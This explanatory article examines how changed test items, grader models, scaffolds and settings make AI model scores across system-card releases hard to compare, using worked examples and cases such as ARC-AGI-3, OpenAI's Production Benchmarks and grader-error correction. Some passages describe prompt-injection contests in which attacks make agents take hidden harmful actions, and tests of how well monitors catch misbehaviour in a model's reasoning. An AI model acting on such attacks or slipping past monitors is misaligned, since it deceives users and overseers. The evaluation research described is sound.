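# How changes in tests, graders and agent software distort comparisons between AI model releases

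## How a score can change when the model does not

AI developers publish test results with each new language model, usually in a system card, a document that describes the model, its risks and the developer's tests. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as write software or break into a practice computer network. Others measure how it behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or keeps to what its user asked for. Readers tend to compare the new results with those from the previous release and treat the difference as progress or decline.

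That reading is sound only if the measurement stayed the same, and often it did not. Between releases, developers rewrite test questions, replace the model that grades the answers, redefine the score, or change the software the tested model runs in. Any of these can change the score of an unchanged model, sometimes by a lot. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public puzzle games with the official software, and 38.3% on the same games after OpenAI changed two settings. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of dropping its oldest part.

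### One test case, from prompt to percentage

An *evaluation suite* is the collection of prompts, tasks or scenarios that an evaluator uses to test a model. For example, a suite about obedience to users' intent might include a scenario in which a folder holds draft and paid invoices, and the user asks the model to delete the drafts. If the model deletes or alters anything else, the case counts as a violation.

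The *evaluation harness*, the software that runs the whole test, makes a fresh copy of the folder and starts the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The scaffold assembles the first message, which begins with the *system prompt*, standing instructions from the developer or operator (say, to ask before any irreversible step), followed by the user's request and a list of tools. It also passes on a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. The model replies with a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or steps.

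An evaluator tests a *snapshot*, one fixed version of a model's weights, but a product name can refer to more than one snapshot. According to OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), after an update in August 2026 "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new snapshot in ChatGPT and the July snapshot in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

When the loop stops, the evaluator can score either the transcript or the outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the transcript as the full record of what the model wrote and did, and the outcome as the state of the environment afterwards. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the invoice case, a short script could check the outcome by comparing the folder before and after, while a *grader*, a language model that scores another model's output,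 could read the transcript. The script and the grader would give different scores to a model that deleted a paid invoice, noticed, and restored it from a backup.

Suppose the suite has 1,000 such scenarios and the grader finds violations in 60. The evaluator reports a *violation rate* of 6%, the share of scenarios in which the model did something its user, operator or developer did not intend or allow. The *setup* is everything that produced the 6% except the model: the suite, grader, metric, scaffold, environment and settings.

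A score can also depend on how the evaluator connects to the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested openly available models through several hosting companies and got different scores for the same model. In one case, a relay service failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting correctly to the host, and the model performed identically at all three effort levels. Epoch AI also notes that the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the generic one that many evaluators use.

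### Separating the model from the measurement

Write S(m, v) for the score of model m on setup v. A reader with two system cards has S(old, v1), the old model on the old setup, and S(new, v2), the new model on the new setup. Adding and subtracting S(old, v2), the score of the old model on the new setup, splits the published difference in two:

S(new, v2) − S(old, v1) = [S(new, v2) − S(old, v2)] + [S(old, v2) − S(old, v1)]

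The first bracket is the same-setup difference, which compares the two models under identical conditions. The second is the *setup effect*, the change in a fixed model's score when only the setup changes. Both brackets contain S(old, v2), which cannot be calculated from the two published scores. To get it, someone has to *rerun* the old model, meaning test it again on the newer model's setup.

In an invented example, a developer skips that rerun. The old model violated its users' intent in 10% of cases on the old setup, and the new model does so in 6% on the new setup, so the developer announces a fall of 4 points. An evaluator then reruns the old model on the new setup and gets 5%. If these figures are exact, the easier setup lowered the old model's rate by 5 points, and the new model's rate is 1 point higher than the old model's on the same setup.

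A change in tests can also hide an improvement. Suppose the developer had instead replaced its old scenarios with harder ones, and the new model scored 12% on them. The published figures would suggest that violations had risen by 2 points. But if the old model scored 20% when rerun on the harder scenarios, the new model would have cut violations by 8 points.

| Invented case | Old model, old setup | New model, new setup | Old model, new setup | Published difference | Same-setup difference | Setup effect |
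|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier setup | 10% | 6% | 5% | −4 | +1 | −5 |
| Harder setup | 10% | 12% | 20% | +2 | −8 | +10 |

### Why one correction does not fit every model

It would be convenient to measure the setup effect once, on a single old model, and then shift every earlier score by the same amount. This works only if the change of setup moves all models equally. The *interaction* is the amount by which it fails to:

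I = [S(new, v2) − S(new, v1)] − [S(old, v2) − S(old, v1)]

In the easier-setup example, the old model's violation rate fell by 5 points, from 10% to 5%. The new model scored 6% on the new setup. Suppose it scores 8% on the old one, so its rate falls by only 2 points. The interaction, which is the difference between the two drops, is then 3 points. The new model does better than the old one on the old setup (8% against 10%) but worse on the new setup (6% against 5%). Subtracting the old model's 5-point drop from the new model's 8% would give a prediction of 3%, half the measured rate. If the interaction had been zero, the new model would have scored 11% on the old setup and been one point worse than the old model on both setups.

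Some interaction between model and setup is hard to avoid because scores stop at 100%, so a model that already scores 97% can gain at most 3 points from any change of setup. Other interactions come from test flaws that affect only certain models. Anthropic describes one in the time-horizon benchmark of METR, an independent evaluator that has since revised its time horizons. In several tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grading required a higher one. Claude models followed the instructions and lost marks for it, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. Fixing such a task gives the largest gains to models that follow the instructions.

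A rerun on a flawed setup can also mislead. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of an Anthropic engineer's work, describes a newer model that had developed a tendency to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once the engineer fixed the defect, much of the newer model's apparent lead disappeared. Testing both models on the same setup rules out differences between setups, but part of the remaining gap may still come from a fault that affects only one model.

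Interaction between models and settings can also put rankings in doubt. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in its *Results*. After OpenAI changed the two settings, the technology news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5. That comparison is weak because the 38.3% comes from the public games, where the model had already scored 13.3% with the official software, well above its 7.78% on the list, and because OpenAI gave no score for Opus 5 with equivalent settings. OpenAI's experiment does establish that changing the setup raised one model's score by 25 points on one set of games. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but found it acceptable if they report settings and cost clearly.

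ARC Prize later tested a successor, GPT-6 Astra, on two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% on an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The results list gives GPT-6 99.95%, which matches the adapter run, but it does not name the harness. The listed score for OpenAI's models rose by 92 points between July and September 2026. If the standard harness did not change over those months, about 55 of those points are the difference between Astra and the earlier model on that harness, and about 37 come from moving Astra to the adapter.

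This split uses the new model's score on the old setup as its midpoint, while the identity above uses the old model's score on the new setup. If the setup change affected both models equally, the two methods would give the same shares. That is doubtful here, because the adapter's benefit varied widely even within Astra. It added 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 80 at low effort, where the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. Every score with the adapter was between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the runs that started lowest had the most room to gain.

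### OpenAI's warning about earlier cards

OpenAI acknowledges the general problem in its August 2026 card. Above a table of scores on disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material, it writes that policies, graders, datasets and evaluations evolve, and that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" to the new ones unless the table includes them. The original GPT-5.6 card had a nearly identical sentence. Changes to policies matter as much as changes to graders or data, because OpenAI scores an answer by whether its policy disallows the content. A revised policy can therefore turn the same answer from a pass into a failure.

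The warning lists the components that may change, but not which ones have changed since the previous card or how much each change affected the scores. A reader comparing two cards therefore knows that the published difference is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

The reader also cannot isolate the effect of the setup by comparing one product's scores in both cards. OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest versions of earlier models, which change over time. Its August table has separate columns for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, the May update and the June update. A difference between a product's scores in two cards may therefore reflect both a new version and a new setup.

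### Setup effects and noise

Scores also move by chance. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, and a different sample of questions would give a somewhat different percentage. Epoch AI measured this kind of variation on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Popular testing programs differ in how they word the prompt and how random they let the model's answers be. When Epoch AI varied both for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with nothing changed varied about as much. Chance predicts roughly this much variation, since the standard error is 3 points for 198 independent questions and a true rate of 77%. So a change of setup does not always have a detectable effect, and Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on this benchmark agree with independent runs.

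Adding questions and repetitions reduces noise but does not remove a setup effect. If each score in the invented fall from 10% to 6% rests on 1,000 independent scenarios, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. The fall is therefore clearly statistically significant, even though no improvement in the model caused it. The deterioration found in the rerun, from 5% to 6%, has a standard error of about 1 point and could well be chance. An evaluator would need about 4,000 scenarios per score for that difference to reach two standard errors, or probably fewer if the evaluator ran both models on the same scenarios and compared them case by case.

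A significant result in one setup can also fail to appear in another. OpenAI found that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. The company said it would investigate the difference.

### Why tests change anyway

Tests become less useful over time, so developers change them even though leaving them alone would avoid setup effects. The most common reason is saturation, which happens when models score so close to the maximum that a better one can't score much higher. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 card that its standard set of disallowed requests had become "relatively saturated" and no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. It now reports results on harder conversations drawn from real use. On ARC-AGI-3, scores for OpenAI's models rose from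 single digits to nearly 100% in about two months.

Errors are another reason. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose marking, as Anthropic discovered, rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made their results impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. To keep the faulty version for the sake of continuity would have meant reporting less than half of what the model could do. (Because Anthropic changed the scaffold along with the tasks and the marking, the 53 points do not show how much each change contributed.)

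Leaked answers instead inflate scores by letting a model do well on problems it has already seen. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned a widely used set of software repair tasks as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place. Later that year, it audited the replacement and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

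Finally, a test's format can keep it from measuring new abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Single questions and answers cannot show what an agent does over hours of work with tools. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's single-step coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo built a new agent-based evaluation to measure those gains.

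A developer that has to replace a test can keep some of its items unchanged as *anchor items*, often with fixed human labels. If the score on an anchor item changes, something other than the item must have changed. For example, suppose people labelled a stored answer as a violation and the old grader agreed, but the new grader passes it. The tested model cannot have caused the change, because both graders scored the same answer.

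## Changed prompt sets and tasks

Developers change the items in a suite by dropping ones that every model passes, adding harder ones, removing faulty ones, or drawing more items from some categories. Even the simplest change, dropping items that every model passes, can make old and new scores useless for comparison. Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, and every model passes 900 of them. On the other 100, an old model passes 60 and a new one passes 70, so their scores are 96% and 97%. If the developer drops the 900 easy prompts, the scores become 60% and 70%. The new model still passes only ten more prompts than the old one, but the gap has grown from 1 point to 10. A reader who compares the old model's 96% with the new model's 70% will wrongly conclude that the new model is much worse. Dropping the easy prompts also means that nobody will notice if a later model starts to fail them.

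### From the Standard set to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI made this kind of change in 2025, when it began to replace its saturated Standard set of disallowed requests with Production Benchmarks, a harder set made up mostly of multi-turn conversations. For a short time it published results on both. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for the two open-weight gpt-oss models and the older o4-mini and GPT-4o. Both sets use the same metric, the share of answers that a grader does not find unsafe under OpenAI's policies. The averages below weight every category equally.

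| Category | Set | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent | Standard | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| | Production | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
| Illicit, violent | Standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Production | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | Standard | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
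| | Production | 96.7% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| Average of all categories | Standard (8) | 99.4% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| | Production (11) | 88.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% |

Comparing scores across the two sets can be badly misleading. On violent illicit requests, gpt-oss-120b scored 81.7% on the Production set, 18.4 points higher than GPT-4o on the same prompts. But GPT-4o scored 100% on the Standard set, 36.7 points higher than on the Production set, so comparing its Standard score with gpt-oss-120b's Production score would make gpt-oss-120b look 18.3 points worse.

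The switch did not affect all models equally. In that category it cost o4-mini only 15.5 points. The order of the models changed as well: GPT-4o had the second-best average on the Standard set and the worst on Production Benchmarks, while gpt-oss-20b rose from last to second. (All four Standard averages lie within 1.5 points of one another, so their order may owe a lot to chance.)

Some of the movement in the averages comes from the mix of categories. The Standard table has one row for hate, harassment and extremism, and the Production table has four. With all 11 Production categories weighted equally, o4-mini leads GPT-4o by 1.4 points. The same answers give it a lead of 3.5 points if those four rows are merged into one, as in the Standard table, because GPT-4o beats o4-mini on three of the four. GPT-4o has the higher score in six of the 11 categories, so an evaluator could reverse the ranking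 by including more prompts from those six. OpenAI publishes scores for each category, which avoid this problem.

The set kept its name after the switch, but scores from before and after may not be comparable. On prompts about threatening hate speech, OpenAI reported a score of 79.5% for o4-mini in the gpt-oss card and 72.4% two days later in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Chance, a revised set or grader, or a new version of o4-mini could each explain the 7-point difference. The difference matters because OpenAI found that gpt-5-main, the fast model in GPT-5, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on these prompts, and put that result in context by noting that o4-mini, with the lower score, performed similarly. Compared with the earlier score, gpt-5-main would have looked worse than o4-mini too.

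The description of the set has also changed. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the conversations representative of production data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes them as representative of "challenging examples" from that data, and says OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 repeats this wording. OpenAI may have changed the set or only its description.

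In both 2026 cards, OpenAI reran earlier models and drew its conclusions from those scores. GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity, and about the same elsewhere. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol differed significantly from the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant only on gore and disallowed sexual content. Sol apparently did worse on both, since OpenAI went on to describe extra safeguards for them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave.

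### Harder versions and faulty tests

A test can become harder while keeping its name and its number of questions. OpenAI uses 350 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to measure how well models troubleshoot virology experiments. In earlier cards, the model had to select a single answer. SecureBio then changed the format so that a question could have several correct answers, and OpenAI adopted this harder version for GPT-5. OpenAI cited an average human score of 40% in the gpt-oss card and a median expert score of 22.1% in the GPT-5 card. An average and a median are not quite the same measure, but such scores give readers some idea of how much a test's difficulty has changed, even when nobody reruns the old models.

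Removing faulty items usually makes a test more accurate, but it changes the trend most for the models the faults affected, as with the METR tasks whose instructions and grading disagreed. It can also bias the trend if developers look for faults only after a bad result. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reported on "monitorability", roughly how well a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading the first model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored somewhat lower overall than GPT-5 Thinking, with large falls on the Memory and Anti-Scheming tests.

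OpenAI's researchers read the disputed cases. In many of the Memory cases, the model's reasoning referred to a planted hint and seemed to use it, and the monitoring model flagged this. The grader counted the flag as a false alarm because it found no effect of the hint on the final answer. OpenAI concluded that much of the measured decline might come from such mismatches, though it could not rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint. OpenAI decided to drop both tests from future cards until it had repaired them.

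That is a good reason to distrust the two tests. But dropping them removes the tests on which the newest model did worst, so the recalculated trend will look better than the original even if OpenAI recalculates every model's score. A fault that raised the new model's score would have been less likely to prompt such a close reading. To guard against this, an evaluator could check a random sample of passes and failures from every test, including those on which the model did well.

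### Selecting prompts that an old model failed

A test set made up of one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each fail 50 of 1,000 prompts, with 20 prompts failed by both. An evaluator then uses the old model's 50 failed prompts as the new test. The old model's recorded answers score 0%. The new model fails the 20 shared prompts and passes the other 30, so it scores 60%. The whole gap comes from the choice of prompts, and a set of the new model's failures would reverse the scores.

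Even a worse model can appear better when the test contains only prompts the old model failed. If the new model had failed 100 of the original 1,000 prompts, including 30 of the 50 that the old model failed, it would have failed twice as often overall but still scored 40% on those 50, compared with the old model's 0%.

Scoring the old model at 0% assumes that it would fail all 50 prompts again. But a model's answers vary, and some of those failures were bad luck. An evaluator can partly correct for this by *resampling*, or having the old model answer the prompts again. If it fails 35 of the 50 this time, it scores 30%, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 30.

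More generally, let pᵢ be the chance that the old model fails prompt i, and qᵢ the chance that the new model does. If a prompt enters the set whenever one answer from the old model fails, the expected failure rates on a large set are approximately:

Old model, resampled: Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ

New model: Σpᵢqᵢ / Σpᵢ

If the old model has a 5% chance of failing each prompt, the first formula gives 5%, and resampling removes the bias. If it always fails some prompts and never fails the others, the formula gives 100%, and resampling does not help. Real models fall between these cases, so even after resampling, an old model keeps part of its disadvantage against an equally good new model that tends to fail different prompts.

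Because OpenAI reruns its earlier models, their scores on Production Benchmarks are far above zero. GPT-4o and o4-mini passed between 57% and 94% of the prompts in each category. The remaining bias depends on which models' failures were used to build the set. A comparison between two models released after OpenAI finished the set would be roughly fair. But if OpenAI added failures by GPT-5.2 Thinking before it tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newer model had an advantage, and part of its improvement on self-harm and illicit requests may not be real. Similarly, if OpenAI selected prompts that GPT-5.5 Instant had failed, GPT-5.6 Sol's weaker results on gore and sexual content would be more convincing, because they appeared despite the newer model's advantage.

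OpenAI also measures factual errors on three sets of prompts, made up of conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, fact-heavy conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If selecting old failures had strongly favoured the new models, their error rates should have fallen most on the flagged conversations. But GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by about 30% on both the flagged and the fact-heavy sets. Selection therefore seems to have mattered little here, perhaps because many of the flagged answers came from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant.

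A neutral rule would choose prompts without regard to how either model being compared had answered them. The simplest such rule is to sample real conversations at random. OpenAI did something close to this before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took conversations representative of GPT-5.2 Thinking's recent traffic, had the new model write the final reply in each, and labelled the replies automatically. The sample is not fully neutral, since GPT-5.2 Thinking had written the earlier replies. But failures are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so 10,000 conversations would contain about five violations, too few to tell two similar models apart.

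An evaluator who needs more failures can pool them from both models. In the example above, the pool contains the 80 prompts that at least one model failed. Each model passes 30 of them, so they correctly get the same score, 37.5%. But the evaluator can't build this pool until the new model exists, and has to build another for the next release.

Another option is to choose prompts using a third model's failures. OpenAI's test for gender stereotypes contains more than 600 prompts that often led GPT-4o-mini to give biased answers. Comparing two other models on these prompts is fair only if each shares about the same proportion of GPT-4o-mini's failures. OpenAI chose the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and divides the measured bias by ten to estimate what users would see. That estimate may be wrong for a new model whose bias shows up in different prompts.

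Overlap with training data can also favour the newer model. OpenAI acknowledges that both of its GPT-5.4 Thinking tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, came from the same data as the model's training. The tests therefore do not show how well the model resists new attacks, and an older model may never have trained on that data. Writing test items after training avoids direct overlap. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had written after training.

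### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to attack AI models, built a prompt-injection benchmark from attacks that models had failed to resist. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest behind the benchmark's first version, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in the final reply. The researchers then took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on all 13 models plus two that had not been in the contest.

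No published study seems to have tested the effect of item replacement directly, by scoring the same series of releases on an old and a new safety suite and comparing the two trends. The Gray Swan experiment comes close, because it shows how much a fixed model's score depends on where the items came from. None of the attacks that had beaten the weak model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on it 1% to 5% of the time, and those that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked more than 10% of the time. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. So if an evaluator replaces attacks that beat weak models with attacks that beat strong ones, every model's measured vulnerability is likely to rise.

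Many attacks failed when rerun on the models they had originally beaten, but for the Claude and GPT families at least half succeeded again. Opus 4.5's overall attack success rate was 2.5%, or about 67 successes. At least 22 of those must have come from the 44 attacks that had originally beaten it. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be at most 1.7%, so being one of the original targets raised its measured vulnerability by about half or more.

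The same bias matters less for weaker models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the contest, and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not. At most nine attacks in each of the 41 scenarios were collected against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 369 of the 2,679 in total. Even if all 369 had worked on it again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 36% of the time, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Being a target in the contest therefore cannot explain most of the improvement, unless contestants also adapted attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro for use against other models.

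In a later version of this benchmark, Anthropic reports only models that were not in the contests. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model with different safeguards, models from the contests typically do worse because contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic says that dropping some older models freed up data and allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The benchmark now has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In its earlier card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and included Gemini 3.1 Pro with a warning that it had been a target.

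Anthropic reports a score for Opus 5 in both cards, so the difference between the two scores gives an estimate of the effect of changing the setup. The main figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | 28 scenarios | 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 2.6% (Mythos 5) | 6.5% (Fable 5) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |

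The headline results in the two cards show the rate falling from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. With both models on the newer benchmark, the rate falls from 4.8% to 1.0%, almost four times as many points. Opus 5 looks more vulnerable under the new setup, which raised its rate by 2.8 points, so comparing the headline results hides most of the improvement. The new setup also raised the rate for the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by a similar factor, about two and a half, and that rate stayed above Opus 5's.

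A change in safeguards may have contributed to the increase, along with the new attacks. Anthropic first tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards. In the second test, it left on classifiers that detect risky requests and can pass them to an older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 5.5% on the earlier benchmark. Replies from Opus 4.8 could have raised Opus 5's rate. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that replies from the fallback model were no easier to attack on this benchmark than the models' own replies, but it doesn't report this comparison for Opus 5.

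A changed test set can also make models look safer. Anthropic's separate test of attacks on browser agents had 129 environments in the Opus 5 card and 110 in the Fable 5.1 card. Between the two cards, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 without safeguards fell from 0.93% to 0.28%, and the number of environments where an attack succeeded fell from nine to two. Removing a few environments where Sonnet 5 was vulnerable would produce this pattern, but other changes to the test could too.

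Leaving out targeted models fixes the most obvious unfairness in the Gray Swan comparison, since no remaining model faces attacks that contestants designed for it. But contests do not affect all the remaining models equally. A new model may be at a disadvantage because it shares weaknesses with a targeted predecessor from the same developer. It may also have an advantage, because Dziemian and colleagues gave participating developers the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Training on those attacks would probably improve a developer's next model's score more than its resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Adaptive attackers, which revise their attacks in response to the model, test that resistance better.

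The damage to the time series is greater. Contests target the leading models of the day, which later comparisons need as baselines. Gray Swan runs new contests regularly, so a model can appear in one card as a new release and drop out of the next because contestants have attacked it in the meantime. The longer the series runs, the fewer models connect its start to its end. Statistical linking can bridge some of these gaps, but only if enough models or items overlap.

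Anthropic could keep more of the history by removing only the attacks that contestants had found against the model under test, as in the calculation for Opus 4.5. The set of attacks would then differ slightly between models, and attacks that contestants had adapted from one model to another would remain. Anthropic could also report results on the original 28 scenarios separately from the nine new ones. If the original attacks are still in the benchmark, this would need no new tests and would show how much of Opus 5's increase from 2.0% to 4.8% came from the new scenarios.

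## Changed grader models

If a developer keeps every prompt and task from the last release but replaces the grader, the score can change because the new grader grades the same transcripts differently. Many safety scores can change in this way because they depend on grader models. A script can check whether an invoice is missing, but not whether an answer about self-harm was acceptable.

### How a grader reaches a verdict

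The evaluation harness gives the grader the transcript and a *rubric*, which is a set of written scoring instructions. In the invoice case, the grader might have to score how far the agent went beyond the user's request on a scale from 0 to 10. The grader writes a short justification and a number. A small program called a parser extracts the number, and the harness counts the case as a violation if the number reaches a threshold, such as 6. With other rubrics, the grader answers yes or no.

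A grader with new weights can produce different results even if the developer keeps the same rubric. It might give a 5 where the old grader gave a 6, and the case would no longer count as a violation. A new prompt can also change scores, for instance by telling the grader to choose the harsher score when in doubt. (The next section covers changes to what counts as a violation.) The grader's tools can affect its scores too. OpenAI gives its grader for factual errors web access, so it can check a recent claim that a grader without a search tool would have to judge from memory.

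### Grader errors and the observed rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no grader. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real violations that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of acceptable transcripts that it flags by mistake. If the true violation rate is p, then

observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain violations, p is 2%. A grader with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 160 of the violations and 98 of the acceptable transcripts, for an observed rate of 2.58%. The developer then switches to a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate. It flags 180 violations and 294 acceptable transcripts, so the observed rate rises to 4.74% even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

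The new grader finds more violations, but that accounts for only 20 of the 216 extra flags. The other 196 are false alarms, which are so numerous because acceptable transcripts outnumber violations 49 to 1. When violations are common, missed violations affect the measured rate more than false alarms do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) plots this pattern for language models that label content, with the measured rate too high when violations are rare and too low when they are common. In the example, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 4.8% for the old grader and 23% for the new one.

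A change of grader can also hide a real improvement. If the next model halves its actual violation rate to 1%, the rate measured by the new grader would be 3.87%, which looks like a 50% increase over the 2.58% in the previous card.

The percentage reductions that developers announce also depend on the grader. Because of false positives, even a perfect model would have an observed violation rate of f. If violations really fall by 80%, from 2% to 0.4%, the old grader shows a fall of 49% and the new one a fall of 29%. In an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported cutting undesirable responses about mental health by 65–80%. Another grader might have given a different percentage for the same answers.

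False positives also accumulate when a test allows an attacker many attempts. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt, and OpenAI notes that with many attempts the grader has to be as robust as the model. Even if a model resists all 50 attacks in a test, a grader with a 1% false-positive rate has a 39% chance of recording at least one success for the attacker, assuming its errors are independent. With a 3% rate, the chance is 78%.

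Grading both models with the same grader removes the floor from the comparison, as long as the grader has the same error rates on both. The observed difference is then (s − f) times the true difference. In the example, the new grader gives 4.74% for the old model and 3.87% for the new one, a fall of 0.87 points, compared with a true fall of 1 point.

### Correcting for the errors

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

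p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction recovers the true 2% from both 2.58% and 4.74%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) proposes it for language-model graders. To estimate s and f, an evaluator needs a *calibration set* of transcripts that people have labelled and the grader has scored.

The correction divides by s − f, known as Youden's J, so it becomes unreliable when a grader flags good and bad transcripts at similar rates. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate. If s equals f, the grader's flags give no information about the true rate.

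Low violation rates are hard to measure even with a good grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. In the calibration set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. If the observed rate is below the false-positive rate, the correction formula gives a negative result, which the study replaces with zero. With only 3 errors in 94 pairs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 9%. An evaluator who uses a calibration set like this to correct an observed violation rate of 2% can't tell whether the true rate is 2% or zero. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 labelled transcripts without violations.

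The formula can't correct the results of a grader that flags nothing, because it returns zero or less whatever the agents did. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer transaction agents that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and flagged no cases at all in one batch. A developer whose grader reports no violations should therefore first check that it can detect them.

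The calibration set must also resemble the transcripts under test. If people label mostly clear cases, the grader's measured accuracy will overstate its accuracy on ambiguous ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends sampling the calibration set the same way as the main measurement.

Comparing models also requires assuming that the grader makes the same errors on each. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using MMLU-Pro, a question set with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. Mistral Large's J, which measures this ability, was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

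| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology (true lead: 4.8 points) | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
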